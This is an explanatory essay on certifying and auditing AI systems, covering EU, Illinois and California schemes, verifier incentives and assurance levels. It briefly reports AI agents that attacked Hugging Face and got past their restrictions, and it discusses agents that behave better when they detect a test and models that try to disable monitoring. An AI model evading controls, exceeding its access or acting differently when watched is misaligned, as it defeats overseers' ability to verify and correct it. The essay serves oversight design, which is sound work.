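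Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a fixed emissions test because their software could recognise it. Regulators measured the exhaust of new models in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and a set pattern of speeds. The software detected these conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced another pass. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the excess emissions in 2014 by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and the EU has since added road tests to its approval of new models.

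| Product | What the certificate covers | Checks that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Steam boiler | One boiler's design and construction | Typically an inspection every year |
| Aircraft | The design | In the US, a yearly inspection for small private aircraft; a continuous programme of checks for airliners |
| Car emissions | A model's exhaust under set conditions | Tests of cars from the production line and in use; in many countries, an inspection of each car every year or two |

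All of these industries still use human inspection. The certificate mainly saves time for the engineers who judge the design. Inspectors and mechanics, who need less specialised knowledge, then look for known faults.

### Which AI systems meet these conditions?

Suppose a hospital buys a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays, and the supplier never updates it. Experts can test the program on X-rays with known answers and count its missed fractures and false alarms. The program doesn't wear out, and the results for one copy apply to every other copy. It is unlikely to detect that it is being tested, although the supplier could have tuned it to the test images.

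A certificate for this program could reasonably last for years. The hospital would still need to check that the program worked on new patients and new X-ray machines. A radiologist who reviewed 299 random cases a year and found no serious errors could rule out a serious error rate of 1%. The review would take about 50 hours a year.

A general-purpose model that its developer updates every month is much harder to certify. By the time a one-year certificate expired, the version that experts examined would be about a dozen releases old. Regression tests could show that old faults had not returned, but people would still have to look for new ones. Users also keep finding new uses for the model, so nobody has a complete list of the ways it can fail.

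An autonomous agent may meet none of the conditions. A customer might give it new tools or access to a payment system without changing its model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved in a way that the designers of their hacking test had not prevented. An agent that recognises a test can also behave better during the test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody programmed it to.

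It would be easier to certify the controls around the agent. An engineer can check whether the agent's account can reach the internet, whether the logs record its actions, and whether an operator can shut it down. But OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions, so specialists would have to try to defeat the controls again after each important change, such as a switch to a more capable model.

### What current schemes examine

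The table lists the main schemes for AI as they stood in November 2026.

| Scheme | Status | What it covers | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Particular high-risk systems | Usually the provider |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | A developer's compliance with the Act and its own safety framework | An independent auditor |
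| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | The fitness of organisations to verify AI | A state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by 2029 | The registration and conduct of AI auditors | A state agency |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Developers' internal controls | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Proposal | Developers and models, from training to use | Verifiers with a state licence |

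None of the laws in the table certifies that a frontier model is safe. For most of the high-risk uses that the EU's AI Act lists, such as assessing creditworthiness, the provider does the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration. An independent body must assess certain biometric systems unless the provider has followed recognised standards, and that body's certificate can last up to four years.

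The Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. A system that continues to learn can change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. People still have to decide whether a change is substantial, monitor the system in use and oversee its decisions.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, and an auditor returns at least once a year. The certificate can remain valid when the company releases a new model because it covers how the company manages AI and doesn't certify the model's behavior.

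### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only state to have required regular outside audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires them. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

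The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take huge amounts of computing power to train. Each must hire an auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor reports any material deviations from the developer's framework and explains how it reached its conclusions. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

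These audits check companies against their own published standards, so a developer that promised less might pass more easily. A pass would show that the developer did roughly what it promised, which is useful, but it wouldn't show that the promised measures were enough.

TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The concern is reasonable, since even the HealthBench physicians, who had written criteria, often disagreed. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But these standards are still new in AI, and auditors will have to use their judgement where the standards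 don't settle a question.

### How California's certificates became a list of verifiers

Early drafts of California's SB 813, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organisations certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, its developer would have had a defence in court. A later draft weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and legislators eventually removed the presumption.

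They also changed the definition of an audit. One draft defined it as checking whether an AI system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final law refers instead to the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply. An auditor may be able to check many of these without testing the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risks. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment terms can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer does and its system later causes harm, a court may consider the audit but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive.

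The law also says the agency should consider whether a verifier has any operational dependence on the company it assesses. Such dependence could be difficult to avoid. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on OpenAI for tokens and used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

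AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, requires anyone who sells AI compliance audits in California to register from 2029. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have also stopped them from joining the company for a year afterwards (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The register also needs staff. The state agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

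Newsom later told the agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027, eight months earlier than the law requires, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

### What California may require next

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers. After the AI attacks of summer 2026, he asked state agencies to reconsider the idea, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations, which appeared in November, have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

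*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a California proposal under which the state would set baseline standards and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

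Fixed tests would therefore be one part of a much larger job for verifiers, because people would have to design the tests, follow each training run and judge the evidence before a shutdown. This would probably take more people than the annual audits in Illinois, but regulators could act before a developer finished a dangerous model.

### Should private organisations verify AI developers?

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, wants governments to set the results that AI developers must achieve and to license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the comprehension audit proposal, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on the developers they oversee. Hadfield later advised on California's November report.

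Supporters argue that this would combine public goals with private expertise. A government would not have to employ every specialist or rewrite a law whenever a test became outdated. Verifiers could compete to find better methods, and the state could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes evaluation as a young field that lacks the infrastructure needed for people to trust AI. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, hopes that independent verifiers could keep factual questions separate from political choices.

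Fathom had an interest in the outcome. In an analysis of an early draft, the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and says it takes no money from companies, but it could still gain influence from a law that gave it this role.

Keller Scholl, a policy researcher, thinks the system would reward lenient verifiers. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares them to the credit rating agencies that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate them, and if it refused to give the top rating, they could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten their survival, while a strict agency would have lost business at once.

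An invented example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer and will lose the contract if it fails the developer's model. If it passes a model that should fail, it faces a 2% chance each year of a $745,000 fine, which is what Scholl says FTX's accountants paid after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The expected cost of leniency is about $15,000 a year, and at the same odds a fine would have to exceed $250 million to outweigh the lost contract. The threat of losing its licence might deter the verifier more, but only if it expected the state to discover the mistake and act on it.

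SB 813's ban on making payment depend on results wouldn't remove this incentive, because the developer could still choose a different verifier next time. The same problem could arise in Illinois, where developers hire their own auditors. Even an assessor that takes no payment depends on developers for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

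California's advisers suggest that state officials could assign evaluations instead. Scholl argues that assigning auditors at random would remove the competition that Fathom hopes will improve testing. That seems too pessimistic, because the state could assign more work to the best verifiers. To identify them, it could give each verifier a model with a known hidden fault, much as an employer plants errors for reviewers to find. This would also reveal poor work within weeks, whereas the rating agencies' mistakes took years to discover.

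The state would need its own experts to build these models and judge the results, and verifiers might be better at finding planted faults than real ones. Having the state assign verifiers also doesn't answer Scholl's other objection, that a verifier's findings would still become political. An official who wanted a particular result could assign the work to a sympathetic verifier.

### How much an audit can claim

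Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose further safeguards, including waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a non-profit body that would oversee the auditors. They also want every audit to state how much confidence readers can have in it. For this they define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. This is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
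- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted. The methods and organisations this would require do not exist yet.
- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

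Suppose a developer claims that its models have never tried to disable their monitoring. An AAL-1 auditor might test one model and read the developer's summary of past incidents. An AAL-2 auditor might also search the original records and interview staff. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nobody had deleted records of an attempt. A fixed test could help at every level, but it could not show whether the records were complete.

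A certificate that doesn't give its level could mislead buyers into assuming that the auditor had checked for deception. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they may benefit if audits become more common. But they also acknowledge that nobody can yet provide the two highest levels.

### Certificates that expire or lapse

An expiry date is the simplest way to stop people from relying on old evidence, but it suits a boiler, which corrodes gradually, better than an AI system, which its developer can change overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

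For example, a certificate for a customer service agent might assume that the model, its instructions and its permissions stay the same, and that no serious incident occurs. Software can check every hour whether the model, instructions or permissions have changed. If the company lets the agent issue refunds, the certificate is suspended until someone assesses the new risk. A serious incident would also suspend it, even if the company had changed nothing, because the incident might reveal a fault that the auditors missed.

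Brundage and colleagues would combine this automatic monitoring with human reviews after major changes and regular deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. People would still have to investigate alarms, interview staff and choose which assumptions to monitor.

The amount of work depends mostly on how many changes count as major. Suppose a full assessment takes 1,000 hours and a developer releases twelve versions a year. Fully assessing every version would take 12,000 hours, or the work of eight people. If only two were major enough to need a full assessment and the other ten needed 100 hours each, the total would fall to 3,000 hours, or the work of two people.

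This gives the developer a strong reason to describe its changes as minor. The 737 MAX suggests that an independent body should decide which changes are minor, or at least check the developer's decision. An auditor could randomly select a few releases that the developer had already classified as minor and assess them fully. Two such checks a year would add at most 1,800 hours, since they would replace two of the shorter reviews.

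### Certifying people and AI together

*READY or Not*, from the data company Scale AI, describes a procedure for testing an AI agent together with the people who review its work. Scale AI's researchers call the result a qualification instead of a certificate, but a certification body could use the same method.

In their main example, an agent reads hospital records to answer questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict, cites evidence and states how confident it is. The hospital would then proceed as follows:

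1. It defines a correct answer and decides how reliable the whole arrangement has to be.
2. It uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review rule that meets the target. For example, the rule might send every answer below a certain level of confidence to a clinician.
3. It freezes the rule and tests it on different cases. The arrangement qualifies only if these results give strong enough statistical evidence that it meets the target.

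Testing on different cases matters because the hospital may have tried hundreds of rules, and one could have done well on the original cases by luck. If an arrangement scored 80% on the new cases, the hospital would need about 270 new cases to show that the arrangement's true reliability was above 76%, the target in the study. Clinicians would need 45 hours to work out the correct answers at ten minutes each.

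The reviews themselves would take far longer. Even the better of the two agents compared earlier needed people to review 29.6% of its cases to qualify. With 1,000 cases a week and ten minutes per review, clinicians would spend about 49 hours a week reviewing, or nearly 2,600 hours a year. Repeating the qualification test every month would add 540 hours. The hospital can use the qualification to work out how many clinicians to employ, and the qualification is valid only while they keep reviewing cases.

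Reliability also depends on how well clinicians review the answers they receive. When a rule only decides which finished answers go to a clinician, the hospital can test the rule on saved answers, but it has to assume a figure for the clinicians' accuracy. If it assumed they were always right when they were actually right 90% of the time, an estimated reliability of 76% would really be about 73%.

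The result applies only to cases like those in the test. If the hospital replaced the agent, it would have to qualify the arrangement again, because the new agent might be confidently wrong about cases the old one would have sent for review. Between tests, the hospital would need to check some of the answers that no clinician reviews, and plant known errors among the answers clinicians do review to see whether they still catch them.
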